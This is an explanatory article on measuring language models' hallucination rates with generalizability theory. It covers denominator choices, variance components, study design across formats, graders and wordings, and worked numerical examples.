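# Measuring the factual reliability of language models with generalizability theory

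## What is a hallucination rate, and how does generalizability theory take one apart?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. A hallucination is a claim in that text that is false or lacks support in documents the user supplied. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its answers that contain at least one hallucination. This rate is an average over particular questions, task formats, prompt wordings and graders, so it changes when any of these change, even if the model stays the same.

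Generalizability theory is a branch of educational measurement developed to address the same difficulty in exams and ratings. Its users divide the variation in a set of scores by source, then work out which conclusions would still hold with a different but equally acceptable test.

### From a question to a percentage

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark (a set of test questions with a scoring rule) from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It is easy to follow from start to finish because *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts and marking instructions along with the results. An automated question writer built on OpenAI's GPT-5 turned facts from authoritative publications into 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in six domains such as law and health. Filters removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy. Each remaining question has one short answer, such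 as a date or a name. The model under test gets no documents or search tools, and its prompt includes the advice that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The percentages come from counting these marks.

Each of these steps involved a choice that could reasonably have been different. The questions could have been multiple choice with four options, and the prompt could have left out the advice about admitting ignorance. Even marking a single number takes judgement. The instructions count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when it is "28". They also accept 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres, which looks like a mistake.

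Jackson and colleagues checked how much scores vary between runs by repeating the full test ten times on a sample of models. The benchmark's main index had a standard deviation below 0.005, so they score each model from a single pass. The 0.005 presumably means half a point on the published scale from −100 to 100, since changing one answer in 6,000 already moves the published index by more than 0.005. The check is useful, but all ten repetitions used the same questions, prompt and grader. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, states that agreement between runs supports generalization only to a universe containing that one prompt and that one grader.

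Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current edition, measures factuality, meaning whether an answer is true of the world. Faithfulness is whether an answer is supported by a text the model has been given. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, whose scoring includes checking every piece of work against the task's source documents. A memo that meets all the other criteria gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A rate for factuality doesn't estimate a rate for faithfulness, or the reverse, because an answer can have either property without the other. For example, if a contract gives the wrong year for a statute, a summary that repeats the year is faithful but false, while one that silently corrects it is true but unfaithful.

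For longer tasks, evaluators must also choose what unit to count. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) tests legal agents, which are models that carry out legal tasks in many steps, and reports the share of attempts with at least one hallucination. This measure treats an attempt with ten kinds of hallucination the same as an attempt with one, so the benchmark also reports the share of applicable kinds of hallucination that each attempt contains, averaged over attempts. An agent could improve on the second measure without changing its score on the first.

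### What the errors are divided by

Most models can decline to answer, so a hallucination rate depends heavily on whether the denominator is all questions or only those answered. Suppose two models take the same 100 questions. Model X gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong, and declines 10. Model Y gets 30 right, gets 15 wrong, and declines 55.

| Errors as a share of | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30 of 100 = 30% | 15 of 100 = 15% |
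| attempted questions | 30 of 90 = 33% | 15 of 45 = 33% |
| questions not answered correctly | 30 of 40 = 75% | 15 of 70 = 21% |

So Y's rate is half of X's, or equal to it, or less than a third of it, and not one answer has changed.

Published work uses all of these. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reserves "hallucination rate" for wrong answers divided by all questions, and separately reports the error rate among attempted questions, which it calls selective risk. The first rate equals the second multiplied by coverage, the share of questions a model attempts. X's 30% is 0.90 × 33%, and Y's 15% is 0.45 × 33%. AA-Omniscience divides incorrect answers by all questions not answered correctly, which is the sum of incorrect, partially correct and declined answers. Artificial Analysis kept this formula in the 2026 edition. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants,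 defines its rate as a share of "incorrect responses", but it counts refusals as incorrect, so its denominator is in effect the same. A program identifies refusals by stock phrases, such as a statement that the answer cannot be determined.

The right denominator for a hallucination rate depends on what the reader needs to know. Someone who will send the model every question and wants to know how often it will return a false answer should divide by all questions. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer the model has already given should divide by attempted questions. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when declining would have been better.

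Real models show the same contrast as X and Y. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Anthropic's smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 56% of GPT-5's attempted answers were wrong, compared with 58% of Haiku's. By that measure GPT-5 was no worse than Haiku, but it attempted far more questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) includes two models with equal knowledge but different hallucination rates. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave replies that matched the benchmark's description of the subject on 38.8% of questions. Their hallucination rates over all questions were 30.0% and 58.7%, because Llama declined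 nearly a third of the questions and Gemma almost none.

Because the hallucination rate divides wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly, a model can have a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly. In September 2026, the lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%. It belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. A rate of 1% means that when the model did not give the right answer, it almost never gave a wrong one, but it does not measure how often the model gave the right answer.

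The same denominator, questions not answered correctly, has the merit that removing questions a model got right does not change its rate. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores (correct minus incorrect answers) fell, although the models had not changed. Removing 20 questions that model X answered correctly raises its errors from 30% to 38% of all questions and from 33% to 43% of attempted ones. Its errors stay at 75% of questions not answered correctly, because the removed questions were never in that denominator.

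### From one error term to several

Choosing a denominator defines the hallucination rate but doesn't show how much the rate would change with other questions, another format or another grader. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, and for decades they addressed it with classical test theory. In that theory, an observed score is the sum of a true score and an error, X = T + E. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, calls E a "single, undifferentiated random error term". Because E combines everything that disturbs the score, an examiner who finds that it is large cannot tell whether more questions or more graders would reduce it.

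In 1951, Lee Cronbach gave test developers a standard formula for reliability, coefficient alpha, which he revisited in *My current thoughts on coefficient alpha and successor procedures* (Cronbach and Shavelson, 2004). *Theory of generalizability* (Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser, 1963) instead treated reliability as how well one can generalize from an observation to a universe of observations. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) extended the idea to measurements that vary in more than one respect, such as a child's score on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. People read the score in the same way whether the child took Form L or Form M, whether Smith or Jones gave the test, and whether it was Tuesday or Friday. They are treating one observation as a stand-in for all the others they would have accepted.

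Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out generalizability theory in full in their 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Brennan and Liao (2020) write in *Generalizability Theory References* that most researchers date the theory from this book, though its origins could be traced back to the 1920s. In *Generalizability Theory*, Shavelson and Webb (1981) quote a passage from the book that gives the central idea. A decision-maker who has one score could have had many others, "any of which would have yielded a usable basis for the decision". The ideal would be the average of all of them.

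Generalizability theory replaces X = T + E with X = T + E₁ + E₂ and so on, with a separate error for each source that the investigator has varied. Its statistical methods come from the analysis of variance, which statisticians already used for experiments. The theory added the requirement that investigators say in advance which other measurements would have been just as good.

### Three models in two formats

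An invented example introduces the vocabulary. Three models, A, B and C, answer questions in two formats, multiple choice and short answer. A model's hallucination rate in each format is the share of all questions that it answers incorrectly. In one version of the results, the models rank in the same order in both formats, while in the other, A and B swap places between formats.

| | Same order: multiple choice | Same order: short answer | Changed order: multiple choice | Changed order: short answer |
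|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Model C | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Average | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The models are the **object of measurement**, the things the scores are meant to distinguish. Task format is a **facet**, which Brennan defines as "a set of similar conditions of measurement". Multiple choice and short answer are two conditions of this facet. Questions, wordings, graders and runs could be further facets. Shavelson and Webb explain that the object of measurement is not a facet, because differences between models are what the evaluator wants to find and so do not count as error. These roles depend on the purpose of the study. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* the objects of measurement are the learners' responses, and language models are a facet because they serve as graders.

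The **universe of generalization** is the full set of conditions to which a conclusion is meant to apply. The person who will use the result has to decide what it includes. Brennan gives the example of an investigator of writing ability who accepts as raters any college instructor with a doctorate in English, and notes that a colleague interested in high-school teachers as raters may find the resulting figures of little use. The two have chosen different universes, and neither is mistaken. Similarly, a law firm whose model will answer only from case files has a narrower universe than the publisher of a general ranking.

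A model's **universe score** is its average over that whole universe, which can only be estimated. If multiple choice and short answer are a sample from a larger set of acceptable formats, then model A's average of 20% in the same-order results is an estimate of its universe score. The term replaces "true score" because the value depends on the choice of universe. A universe score also need not be accurate. If every acceptable grader misjudges the same kind of answer, the universe score includes that error.

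Each rate in the table is the sum of four terms: the overall average, the effect of the model, the effect of the format, and a remainder.

$$X_{mf} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_f + \nu_{mf}$$

Model A's rate in multiple choice is 10% in both versions, but it breaks down differently. In the same-order results, the overall average is 30%, and A's average and the multiple-choice average are each 10 points below it, so the sum is 30 − 10 − 10 + 0 = 10. In the changed-order results, A's average is 25%, so the sum is 30 − 5 − 10 − 5 = 10. The final −5 means that A's rate drops 5 points more in multiple choice than the average rate across models does.

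A **variance component** is the variance of one of these effects, and the components add up to the variance of single scores. The example has the following components, in squared percentage points.

| Variance component | Same order | Changed order |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 | 50 |
| Format | 200 | 183 |
| Model × format | 0 | 50 |

In the same-order results, these are the variance of the three model averages (20, 30 and 40) and the variance of the two format averages (20 and 40). In the changed-order results, the remainders have a variance of 50, and part of that is included in the variance of the averages and has to be subtracted. For example, the model averages of 25, 25 and 40 have a variance of 75, of which 25 (half of 50) comes from the remainders. Three models and two formats are far too few for reliable estimates.

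Model × format is an **interaction**, meaning variation that arises because a condition affects some models more than others. An interaction can change the models' ranking or only widen the gap between two of them. With one rate per model and format, this component also includes all unidentified sources of variation. The format component does not affect the ranking, because it reflects shifts shared by all models, such as a harder format adding 20 points to every model's rate.

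The example has a **crossed** design, in which every model is tested in every format. In a **nested** design, each model is tested under its own conditions, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the conditions. Suppose one developer reports model C's rate in multiple choice and another reports model A's rate in short answer. In the same-order results both figures are 30%, so the models look equal, even though A does 20 points better than C in either format. Some conditions are naturally nested. Runs, for example, are nested within each combination of the other conditions, because run number 1 on one prompt has nothing in common with run number 1 on another.

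A facet is **random** when its conditions are a sample from a larger set that the conclusion should cover, and **fixed** when the conclusion concerns only the conditions in the test. Questions are nearly always random, because hardly anyone wants a conclusion about only the 6,000 questions on a benchmark. Format could be either. A company whose product uses only multiple choice can treat format as fixed, and differences between formats then no longer count as error.

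Fixing a facet makes a measurement look more dependable but narrows the claim it supports. In Brennan's example, an investigator of writing ability plans a test with three essay prompts and two raters. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calculates the test's dependability with and without fixing the prompts. From the same data, the coefficient for ranking writers, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.74 if the conclusion should hold for other essay prompts too, and 0.88 if it concerns only those three.

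A **G-study**, or generalizability study, estimates the variance components. A **D-study**, or decision study, uses them to predict how dependable a proposed evaluation would be. In 1965, Gleser and colleagues used "D-study" to mean collecting the scores for the decision. The publisher of a college aptitude test ran the G-study, and admissions staff then used its estimates to judge the accuracy of the scores they collected. Later authors put more emphasis on planning the evaluation.

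Planning is unusually flexible for language models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) contrasts automated grading with the classical case, in which the planner had to work out how many human raters, questions and occasions a study could afford. In automated grading, adding questions, wordings or repetitions only requires more calls to a model, so a planner can trade any of them against the others within one budget.

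### Ranking models and stating a rate

A D-study ends in one of two coefficients, and the choice between them follows from the use of the scores. Suppose the evaluation averages each model's rate over *n* formats, drawn at random and the same for all models. The error that affects comparisons between models, or relative error, contains only the interaction. The error that affects the level of a score, or absolute error, contains the format component as well, because an evaluator who happens to draw hard formats will report rates that are too high for everyone. Averaging over *n* formats divides each component by *n*. The **generalizability coefficient**, Eρ², and the **dependability coefficient**, Φ, are then

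$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mf}/n} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_f/n + \sigma^2_{mf}/n}$$

where σ²ₘ is the universe-score variance, that is, the variance component for models. Both run from 0 to 1, and Φ can never exceed Eρ². NCME describes Eρ² as the squared correlation one can expect between observed scores and universe scores, and notes that for a crossed design with a single facet it is identical to Cronbach's alpha. With the components from the example:

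| Number of formats | Same order: Eρ² | Same order: Φ | Changed order: Eρ² | Changed order: Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

Eρ² applies when the goal is to rank models, for instance to pick the most reliable of three. In the same-order results, one format is enough for that, since every format gives the same ranking. Φ applies when the rate itself matters, as it does for a buyer who will accept a model only if fewer than 5% of its answers are false. One format is then a poor basis even in the same-order results, because the reported rate differs by 20 points between multiple choice and short answer.

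Authors do not use these names consistently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, defines a "generalizability coefficient" whose denominator includes the variance between questions, which is usually called Φ. For the changed-order results with a single format, the coefficient is 0.50 without that variance and 0.18 with it, so readers should check what the denominator contains, whichever name is used.

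Both coefficients also depend on how much the models differ. If the variance between models in the changed-order results were 5 instead of 50, and the format and interaction components stayed the same, Eρ² with one format would fall from 0.50 to 0.09, although the measurement would be just as precise. Neither coefficient is defined for a single model, because there is no variance between models, but the standard error still is. It is the square root of the absolute error variance, and in the changed-order results it is about 15 percentage points with one format and 11 with two. A hallucination rate for a single model should be published with this standard error.

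## How is a G-study of factual reliability designed?

The evaluator makes most of the decisions in a G-study before any model answers a question. They choose what to distinguish with the scores, then which conditions to vary and in what combinations. A poor choice of combinations is the hardest to correct later, because no analysis can separate the effects of two conditions that always changed together.

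### Models as the object of measurement

In generalizability studies, language models are often the graders, and the object of measurement is something else. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two people and seven language models score 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese, with the student as the object of measurement. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate the teaching in transcripts of school mathematics lessons. Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimates one overall average, such as the share of a set of chatbot responses that graders consider safe, and treats the responses as a source of error.

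In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) says that both Messing and Song et al. treat the item as the object of measurement. That is not quite accurate for either, but Anand is right that such designs don't show how well a test separates one model from another. Anand's own study treats the tested system as the object of measurement.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 12 models answer the same 120 questions once each, and an answer scores 100 if it is false and 0 otherwise. The variance components are 10 for models, 900 for questions and 1,200 for the remainder, which includes the interaction between models and questions. The generalizability coefficient then depends on the object:

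$$\text{questions: } \frac{900}{900 + 1200/12} = 0.90 \qquad\qquad \text{models: } \frac{10}{10 + 1200/120} = 0.50$$

The same 1,440 answers identify the hard questions dependably but rank the models poorly. The 0.90 applies only to the questions, so it does not support a ranking of models.

A study that makes claims about models, rather than about systems, should also treat the prompt set-up as a facet. Anand's 42 systems are 14 models, each with three prompt set-ups, and on one of the four question sets more than half of the variance between systems came from the set-ups.

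The evaluator must also specify what counts as part of the model. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search switched on, because that is the product people use. In a side experiment, accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. A chatbot with search is a different object of measurement from the same chatbot without it, so a published rate should state the version, the reasoning setting and the tools.

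The number of models limits how precisely a G-study can estimate the variance between them. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates this variance for a measure of hallucination in six models and warns that the figure is indicative rather than precise. If models' true rates follow a normal distribution and other error is negligible, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from six models runs from 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. With 12 models, it still runs from 0.5 to nearly 3 times the estimate.

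### Which conditions are admissible?

The rest of the design has six facets. The numbers below belong to an illustrative study of 12 models.

| Facet | Conditions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Format | multiple choice, short answer, long answer | fixed |
| Domain | 6 named subject areas | fixed |
| Question | 20 facts in each domain | random, nested in domain |
| Wording | 4 for each format | random, nested in format |
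| Grader | 3, for short and long answers | random or fixed, depending on the claim |
| Run | 2 answers to each prompt | random, nested in all other conditions |

Questions are nested in domains because a question about drug doses cannot also be about contract law. A domain's average therefore depends partly on which facts the evaluator drew. For a model with a true rate of 30% in a domain, an average over 20 facts has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

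Evaluators choose formats and domains on purpose, so treating them as fixed is usually more honest. Song and colleagues do this with the two kinds of task in their exam, a story and an email reply. Every edition of the exam would include both kinds but use new tasks, so the kinds are fixed and the tasks within them are random. They use multivariate generalizability theory, which estimates separate variance components for each kind of task and the covariances between the two kinds. Applied to hallucination rates, this method would estimate the variance between models in each format and show whether models that do well in one format also do well in another.

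Treating format as random would support a broader claim, but three formats are too few to estimate the variance well. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, for example, the variance component for three graders was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat graders as fixed or random. Messing treats them as fixed because researchers select them deliberately and seldom want to generalize to graders at large. Anand treats them as random and argues that a reliability figure means little without a statement of which graders are admissible. Anand's panel had nine graders, six of which were current models from two companies at three levels of capability. The others were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a copy of one of the six accessed through a different provider. Anand bases the main conclusions on the six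 because nobody would use the other three as graders in practice. Treating graders as random seems the better default for a published hallucination rate, because readers will assume that a different grader would also mark the same answers false.

A G-study needs a rule for which prompt wordings to include. Messing requires all wordings to share the same task or marking scheme, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. One of Messing's own wordings broke this rule and caused many answers to be cut off. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends that two experts confirm the wordings are equivalent before data collection starts. It also warns that near-identical wordings make a model look more stable than it is. The tutorial lets the output format vary between wordings, which Messing forbids. If format is a separate facet, Messing's stricter rule is necessary,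 because otherwise some of the variation due to format will be counted in the wording component.

A G-study of hallucination rates also has to account for what models are told about declining to answer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each factual question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five decoding settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of words. One instruction told the model to say it didn't know if it was uncertain. Because this can change how often a model declines, an evaluator should either give every model the same advice about declining or make the advice a facet separate from wording.

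Kim and colleagues also checked that their paraphrases gave no hints. They compared the probability a model assigned to the correct answer A after the paraphrase V with the probability after the original question Q:

$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

A value well above zero would mean that the paraphrase had given something away. Theirs centred near zero.

Each paraphrase belongs to a single question, so paraphrases are nested in questions and can't be used to test whether a style of wording raises the rate in general. Instruction templates, such as four ways of asking for a brief answer, can be crossed with questions because every template applies to every question. The illustrative study uses templates, with a separate set of four for each format.

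A repeated run can generate a new answer or grade the same answer again, and these involve different errors. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents whose measures include faithfulness, separates these errors by collecting five attempts at each scenario and grading each attempt three times. Anand's three runs repeat only the grading. In the illustrative study, the two runs are two answers to the same prompt at one fixed decoding setting.

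### The same fact in every format

An evaluator who uses different questions in each format cannot tell whether a gap in accuracy comes from the format or from the questions. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), a test of knowledge about a project-management method, has 32 questions in each of three formats. Average accuracy was about 94% on multiple-choice questions with one right option and 88% on those with several. The paper attributes the difference to the format, but the questions were different too. For a single model scoring around 90%, the difference in accuracy between two random sets of 32 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the 6-point gap.

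The questions in each format should test the same fact, for example that tungsten is the element with atomic number 74. The multiple-choice version asks which element has that number and gives four options, while the short-answer version asks the same question without the options. A long-answer version could ask for a paragraph about the element with atomic number 74, including its name and main uses. For the comparison across formats, the grader marks only the name. False claims about the uses should be scored separately, because the other formats give the model no chance to make them.

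Converting existing multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones takes less work but is riskier. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) includes the instructions its researchers gave a language model for doing this. The model first checks whether a well-informed person could answer the question without the options. For example, a question asking which of the following structures is part of the small intestine has several right answers without the options, so the rewritten question has to be more specific.

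Errors in converting questions from one format to another can account for a substantial part of an apparent format effect. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open form. An audit found that the open versions of 3 of the 50 general-knowledge questions still referred to the missing answer options. Removing those three questions reduced the models' advantage in multiple choice from 8.8 to 6.0 percentage points.

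Some conversions change the task itself. *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA* (2025) turns questions from two hallucination benchmarks into open questions, multiple choice and an odd-one-out task. A model that can answer the original question correctly may still pick the wrong odd one out because it sorted the items badly. Designs that keep the content constant are easier to interpret. *ClinEdge* (2026), a medical benchmark, has six patient cases in which the patient, the image and the clinical question stay the same and only the form of the answer changes.

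If a multiple-choice question has no option for declining, a model that doesn't know the answer has to guess, and with four options it will be right a quarter of the time. Its rate of correct answers over all questions then can't be compared with the rate from a short-answer test that allowed declining. The position of the right option can also matter, so Suzgun and colleagues rotated it from A to E in a fixed order so that a model that tends to pick A would gain no advantage.

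### The score model

A program can mark multiple-choice answers by reading the chosen letter, but short and long answers need a grader that can judge whether two phrasings mean the same thing. Graders therefore can't be fully crossed with formats. Suzgun and colleagues used three graders, only on free responses. Gringras used a program to mark multiple choice and a language model to mark open answers, and points out that the resulting gaps between formats reflect both the format and the marking. An evaluator could also send the multiple-choice answers to the graders, but they would have almost nothing to disagree about.

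Anand's model for a design with one format is a good starting point. With m for the model (in Anand's case the system), q for the question, g for the grader and r for the run, a score is

$$X_{mqgr} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_q + \nu_g + \nu_{mq} + \nu_{mg} + \nu_{qg} + \nu_{mqg} + \nu_{r:mqg}$$

The colon means "nested in". Anand used three runs because a single run cannot separate the last two terms.

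The illustrative study adds formats (f), domains (d) and wordings (w). For short and long answers its score model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
X = \mu &+ \nu_m + \nu_f + \nu_d + \nu_{q:d} + \nu_{w:f} + \nu_g \\
&+ \nu_{mf} + \nu_{md} + \nu_{mq:d} + \nu_{mw:f} + \nu_{mg} \\
&+ \nu_{fq:d} + \nu_{mfq:d} + \nu_{r:mfqw} + \varepsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

X is 1 if the answer is false and 0 if it is correct or the model declined to answer, so its average is the hallucination rate over all questions. The first line contains the main effects. The last term, ε, contains the remaining interactions and grading noise. The other terms have the following meanings.

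| Term | What a large component would mean | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Model × format | some models lose more than others when the options disappear | ranking and rate |
| Model × domain | models have different strong subjects | ranking and rate |
| Model × question | models get different facts wrong within a domain | ranking and rate |
| Model × wording | a phrasing suits some models better than others | ranking and rate |
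| Model × grader | a grader is lenient towards particular models | ranking and rate |
| Format × question | some facts are easy to recognize but hard to recall, for every model | rate |
| Model × format × question | a model errs on a fact in one format only, and other models do not share the pattern | ranking and rate |
| Run | a model answers the same prompt differently the second time | ranking and rate |

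As Anand stresses, extra questions do nothing to reduce the interaction between model and grader. Only extra graders do.

The terms for graders don't apply to multiple choice, so the practical solution is to run two analyses. One covers all three formats with a single mark per answer, which for short and long answers can be the graders' majority verdict. The other covers only short and long answers and keeps each grader's marks separate.

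The analysis has to match the design, or the extra data collection is wasted. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, repeats each prompt many times on several language models. But its reported variance components come from a statistical model with one random effect, for the combination of language model and prompt, so they do not separate variation due to the language model from variation due to the prompt.

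### Counting the cost

The fully crossed study has 6 domains with 20 facts each, or 120 facts. Twelve models, three formats, four wordings and two runs make

$$12 \times 120 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 = 34{,}560 \text{ answers}$$

If three graders mark every answer, they produce 103,680 grades. A program can mark the multiple-choice answers, which are a third of the total, so the graders need to produce only 69,120.

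Messing recommends starting with a small pilot that crosses the factors likely to vary in use, and reports that one such pilot led to the same qualitative recommendations as a full run eight times its size. A pilot for the illustrative study could keep every format, domain, wording and grader but use only six models and three facts per domain. It would show roughly which facets are worth spending money on, but its estimate of the variance between models would be very imprecise.

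The alternative is a partly crossed design, which keeps all the models and facts but leaves out some combinations. Each fact could appear in two of the four wordings, with every pair of wordings used equally often. Two facts per domain could get a second run. One grader could mark all the answers and the other two a random quarter.

| | Fully crossed | Crossed pilot | Partly crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
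| Models | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Facts | 120 | 18 | 120 |
| Formats | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wordings per fact and format | 4 | 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Runs | 2 | 2 | 1, and a second for 12 facts |
| Answers | 34,560 | 2,592 | 9,504 |
| Grades from judging graders | 69,120 | 5,184 | 9,504 |

The partly crossed design needs fewer than a fifth of the calls that a fully crossed design needs, counting answers and grades together. It works only if the evaluator plans which combinations to leave out. All models must receive the same facts in the same wordings, or differences between models will mix with differences between prompts. The answers that go to all three graders must be a random sample. If the evaluator sends only the doubtful ones, the graders will seem to disagree more than they do overall.

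### Faults in data collection

Technical faults can remove a facet from the data without leaving an obvious gap. Anand sent requests through a gateway, a service that passes them on to the companies that run the models. The gateway stored earlier replies, and at first 99.8% of repeated calls returned a copy of the first reply. The variance between runs came out as zero, so the graders looked perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the fault because the log included an identifier for each response. The identifier is a better check than the text, because a grader's whole reply may be a single number and separate replies can easily match.

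Copies of longer answers are easier to spot. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model's replies under different decoding settings matched word for word only 34% of the time, although they classified the replies the same way 85% of the time. If nearly all second answers in a hallucination study are identical to the first, they probably came from a cache.

Anand also found that some graders returned empty replies, because they were models that reason before they answer and the length limit left room only for a score. In one part of the study, a grader failed so often that Anand dropped it, along with 12 of the 50 questions. To compare the results fairly with those from another marking scheme, Anand repeated both analyses on the 38 systems, 33 questions and 8 graders that the two schemes had in common.

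Length limits also affect the models under test. About 15% of the answers in Anand's study were cut off at the limit, which penalized wordy models. In a hallucination study, the limit could instead favor wordy models, because an answer may be cut off before it reaches a false claim.

Unusable answers need their own category, because a model that finds the right fact but breaks the format has not hallucinated. Suzgun and colleagues retried badly formatted multiple-choice replies up to three times and then counted them as wrong. Formatting accounted for 9% of the 1,497 errors they classified. Leaving unusable answers out is safe only if they are few and unrelated to the score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* deleted 3% of simulated ratings at random and found that no variance component changed by more than 0.001, but real failures cluster in particular models and formats.

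### What existing studies cross

Repeated searches of the preprint server arXiv, the latest in December 2026, found no study of hallucination rates that crosses format, domain, wording, grader and model. The searches did not cover work published only elsewhere.

The closest design for factual errors is the format check by Suzgun and colleagues. They asked six chatbots one day's news questions from six regional BBC services, in both multiple-choice and free-response form, which gave 850 pairs of answers. One chatbot was given only 100 of the 150 questions, and the researchers describe no variation in wording. Messing does vary the wording, in an analysis of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU that crosses 200 questions with four wordings, three models and eight runs, but only in multiple choice. Other decompositions concern different abilities. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), for example, measures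 how stable models and prompting strategies are on reasoning tasks.

| Study | What it scores | Object of measurement | Conditions crossed or nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | factual answers about news | chatbot | question × format, in six regions; three graders on free responses |
| Messing, MMLU analysis | multiple-choice knowledge | overall average | question × wording × temperature × model, with runs |
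| Kim and colleagues | factual answers | question, for one model at a time | paraphrase × instruction × decoding setting |
| *ClinEdge* | answers about patient cases | model | case × format |
| Gringras, format experiment | safety and general knowledge | model | question × format × prompting set-up, in five benchmarks |
| *EVA-Bench* | voice agents, including faithfulness | agent | attempts nested in scenarios, repeated gradings nested in attempts, in three domains |
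| *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* | hallucination and recognition | model | variance between models only |
| Anand | quality of answers | system | question × grader, with repeated gradings |
| *ReasonBENCH* | reasoning | model or strategy | question within benchmark, with runs |
| Messing, safety analysis | safety of responses | overall average | response × wording × temperature × grader, with runs |
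| Song and colleagues | student essays | student | task × grader, with tasks nested in two kinds |
| *How many prompts, models, and runs?* | learners' written requests (simulated) | response | wording × grader, with runs nested |
| Hardy and Kim | teaching in lesson transcripts | rating criterion and transcript | grader × type of prompt |
| *The Dice Roll Method* | brand recommendations | prompt | prompt × run within each model |

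## How are variance components estimated from right-or-wrong answers?

An evaluator scores each false answer as 1 and every other answer as 0. The oldest method for estimating variance components from the resulting table requires only averages, and anyone can work through a small table by hand. In this invented example, four models answer the same five questions once each.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Rate |
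|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

### From averages to components

Written as proportions, the four rates have a variance of 0.067. Some of this variance comes from chance. With only five questions, even four equally reliable models would get different rates, because each would err on different questions. The evaluator has to estimate the variance due to chance and subtract it to estimate how much comes from real differences between the models.

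The method starts from three mean squares. With $n_m$ models and $n_q$ questions, they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
MS_m &= \frac{n_q}{n_m-1}\sum_m(\bar X_m-\bar X)^2 = \frac{5}{3}\times 0.20 = 0.333\\
MS_q &= \frac{n_m}{n_q-1}\sum_q(\bar X_q-\bar X)^2 = \frac{4}{4}\times 0.375 = 0.375\\
MS_{mq} &= \frac{\sum_{m,q}(X_{mq}-\bar X_m-\bar X_q+\bar X)^2}{(n_m-1)(n_q-1)} = \frac{2.5}{12} = 0.208
\end{aligned}
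$$

The third measures what remains of each answer after subtracting the effects of its model and its question.

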